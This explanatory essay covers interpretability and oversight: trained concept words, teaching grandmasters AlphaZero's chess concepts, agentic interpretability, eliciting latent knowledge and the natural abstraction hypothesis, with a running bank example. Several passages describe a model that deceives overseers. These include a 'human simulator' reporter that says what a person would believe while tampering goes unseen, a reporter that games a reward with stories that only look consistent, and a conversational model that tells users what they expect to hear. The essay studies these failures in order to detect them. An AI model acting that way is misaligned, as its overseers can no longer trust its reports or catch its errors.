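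New words should also combine with each other as ordinary words do, but so far they do so only partly. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for two properties at once, the average score was 52%, rising to 76% for words trained with more varied phrasing. In the study by Park and colleagues, a request for a child-friendly answer closed 69.2% of the gap on child-friendliness, but only 23.4% when the "short" word was added.

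An overseer could use this method if she reliably recognises misleading replies but can't describe her concept. She would need access to the model's embeddings, and the trained word could pick up accidental differences between her examples, as a probe can. But unlike a probe, which only detects a concept, the trained word can be put in the instruction to change the model's verdicts.

### Teaching people a machine's concept

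A trained word can also stand for a concept that belongs to the model. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the average self-rating was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The good answer they looked at was effusive, and the bad one was a refusal. People can learn a little about Gemma's preferences from this, but having a word for the concept doesn't teach them to apply it.

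Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess champions ideas that people may not have had before. AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Before each move, it explores many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates most highly. The researchers compared the network's activations along the chosen continuation, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few large entries as possible, for which:

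v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Such a v represents something more strongly present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses. The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were more likely to involve advanced ideas.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from those of human grandmasters, and it removed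 27.1% of the remainder. At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

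| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero took two moves to get the bishop to the same square, using the extra move to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, that trade gives up nine points for six, and it would have lost the game without the pawn's advance. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The researchers admit it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

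The results are encouraging but limited. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error calculated from their published counts is at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the reported figure suggests. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves, although the researchers think players at this level are less susceptible to that. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers used such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions that illustrated the concept.

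Most oversight also lacks something chess has, a strong program that can check whether an unusual move is good. If the bank's model flags a reply that the overseer considers sound, she may have missed something or the model may be wrong. Suppose it keeps flagging replies that promise interest of "up to 4%" on an account that usually pays 2%. She can ask a sample of customers what rate they expect. If many of them expect 4%, she has learned something about misleading replies from the model. If they understand the phrase correctly, she has found an error in the model's concept.

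### Letting the model do the teaching

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero any questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through conversation. The model would work out what the user knows and what confuses her, then choose explanations and examples to suit her. For example, a chess model could detect that a player understands sacrifices but not long-term positional play, and set puzzles that teach positional play.

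They have not tested the proposal in an experiment, but they suggest evaluating it by having the user predict, after the conversation, how the model would apply its concept to new cases. At the bank, the overseer could discuss "misleading" with the model and then predict its verdicts on 40 new replies, half of which it flags. If she gets 34 right and a colleague who has not talked to the model gets 25, she has probably learned something about its concept. Unlike plug-in evaluation, this test measures a person's understanding. It would also have exposed the flaw in the description of the "wrong" word, because readers would have predicted random strings.

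Conversations are harder to study than a probe or a list of features. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on the path a conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They note that models know little about why they behave as they do, much as native speakers follow rules of grammar they can't explain. They suggest that the model write a summary at the end of each conversation for other people to check.

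The method also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues recommend direct inspection for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two methods. Researchers would change something inside a model while asking it to explain what happened, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers had made themselves. Without such a check, a model that knows its user well may tell her what she expects to hear.

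### Concepts the overseer can't apply

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about that possibility. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A prediction model receives a camera recording and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People approve plans whose predicted recordings look good, but some plans are too complicated for them to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted recording would look just as good.

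The people in this story have the concept of the diamond being in the vault, but they can't tell from the recording whether it is. The prediction model probably represents the tampering somewhere, since it has to account for it to predict the recording correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

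The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge, but two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One, a direct translator, translates what the prediction model represents about the diamond into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person who saw the recording would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Human label |
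|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes, which is wrong |

Any finite set of cases fits more than one concept, but until now the overseer could write a new case to distinguish the concepts that worried her. Here she can still write the case, but she can't reliably label it, because the two reporters disagree only where a person would be wrong about what happened.

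Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If the overseer mislabelled ten of 1,000 replies, as she did when she approved the savings answer without knowing about the lost interest, a model that predicts her opinion can match all 1,000 labels. A model that correctly reports which replies mislead customers can match only 990, so training would push it towards repeating her mistakes.

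A similar case could arise at the bank even if all the labels were correct. Suppose the bank sells an investment whose return depends on a formula that none of its staff can fully work out, and the assistant describes it as "low risk". The overseer's concept still applies, but she doesn't know whether the reply has left the customer with a false belief. A direct translator would flag the reply if the model's own predictions showed a high risk, while a human simulator would pass it because the overseer would see nothing wrong.

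### Matching the model's variables to ours

Part of the difficulty is that the prediction model may describe the world with different variables from ours, so someone has to find out how the two sets correspond. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology identification. For simplicity, they treat both the model and the person as networks of variables linked by probabilities. The person might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The model might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translation is then easy, because one can find the point where the diamond is and look up which of the person's categories it belongs to.

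Other mismatches would be harder. The model might represent the world in terms of atoms, or predict what people do from principles about society that don't refer to individual beliefs. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about messy differences, in which much of what the model computes doesn't match any concept a person would recognise.

They tested proposed solutions on paper by looking for a case in which each would fail. One proposal was to have the labels provided by a person who has secretly tampered with the camera, so that the labels are correct even when other people are fooled. These labels would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick known to people would pass, and it could still miss a trick that no person knows.

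Another idea is to prefer the simpler reporter. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may get longer as the prediction model gets larger, and could become more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state, since the human simulator's answers depend only on the recording. A bad reporter could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the recording.

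These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce. They look for a worst-case solution because they fear that methods that work on today's systems may stop working on more capable ones without much warning.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The translation would be much easier if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts as people. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural, roughly in the sense that they correspond to parts of the physical world that affect distant things only through a small amount of information. For instance, calculating how a planet pulls on a distant spacecraft requires the planet's mass and position but not the location of every rock. Any system that has to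 predict such effects would benefit from treating the planet as one thing.

If the hypothesis is true, many kinds of AI system will learn concepts similar to ours, including concepts of things people care about. The prediction model would then probably have something close to our variable for the diamond's location, and the dictionary could be short. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of this research, distinguishes the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what makes an abstraction natural. The claim could be true even if his account is wrong.

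AlphaZero provides some support for the general claim. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although its training neither included human games nor rewarded it for thinking like a person. Many of these concepts became readable around the time the program's opening play rapidly improved. However, chess is a small domain in which AlphaZero and human players have the same goal, which should make them unusually likely to arrive at the same concepts.

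*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from another chess program. The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Alternatively, the network may use the human concepts early on and no longer need to keep them in a readable form once it is choosing a move.

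The experiment with the grandmasters suggests both that AlphaZero has concepts people lacked and that people can learn some of them, so they are not completely alien. However, the researchers had first discarded the candidates that another program couldn't learn. Some of those were probably useless, but the grandmasters' success is not evidence about any that were useful and impossible to teach.

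Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will converge on human concepts. They accept that the overlap has grown as models have approached human ability, but expect it to shrink once models know things that people don't. They also cite cases where changing one seemingly meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes a model's answer, and people haven't been able to work out why. Neither point is decisive, because a system can know far more than people about planets and still have the concept of a planet, and an odd reaction to one word may be a flaw in how a model applies a familiar concept.

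A stronger objection is that a concept's usefulness depends partly on what a system is for. Suppose the bank trains a model to predict complaints. A customer who never notices that he has lost his interest won't complain, so a concept that groups him with the other misled customers may be of little use to the model.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain how to get the direct translator instead of the human simulator. Suppose the model represents what a customer falsely believes about his account because this helps predict what he will do. It may also represent what the overseer believes, because this helps predict which replies she will approve. Both could be natural concepts, and her labels may not show which one the model should report. Shared concepts would make an honest answer easier to express, but training would still have to reward that answer over the one she expects.

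### Testing with knowledge that someone else has

The overseer can test for the human simulator on a small scale if somebody knows more than the people who provide the labels. Suppose the bank asks staff who have never heard of the lost interest to label several hundred replies about other products. It trains a model on these labels, gives it the full terms of every account, and asks it to judge the savings answer, which the compliance officer knows should fail. If the model passes the answer, it may be predicting what the staff would say. To rule out simpler explanations, the overseer should check that the model can state the interest rule when asked and that it flags omissions the staff do know about.

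She can also look for inconsistencies, as Christiano and colleagues suggest. For example, she could write two replies that hide the same loss, one in a way a careful reader would notice and the other in a way almost nobody would. If the model flags only the first, it may be reporting what people can detect.

These tests can expose a model that copies the staff, but a model that passes them could still be simulating the compliance officer. No one at the bank can label the replies about the complicated investment in advance. The overseer could follow the customers who bought it and compare what they expected with what they received. But this might take years, and by then the bank could have sent the same reply to thousands of other customers.
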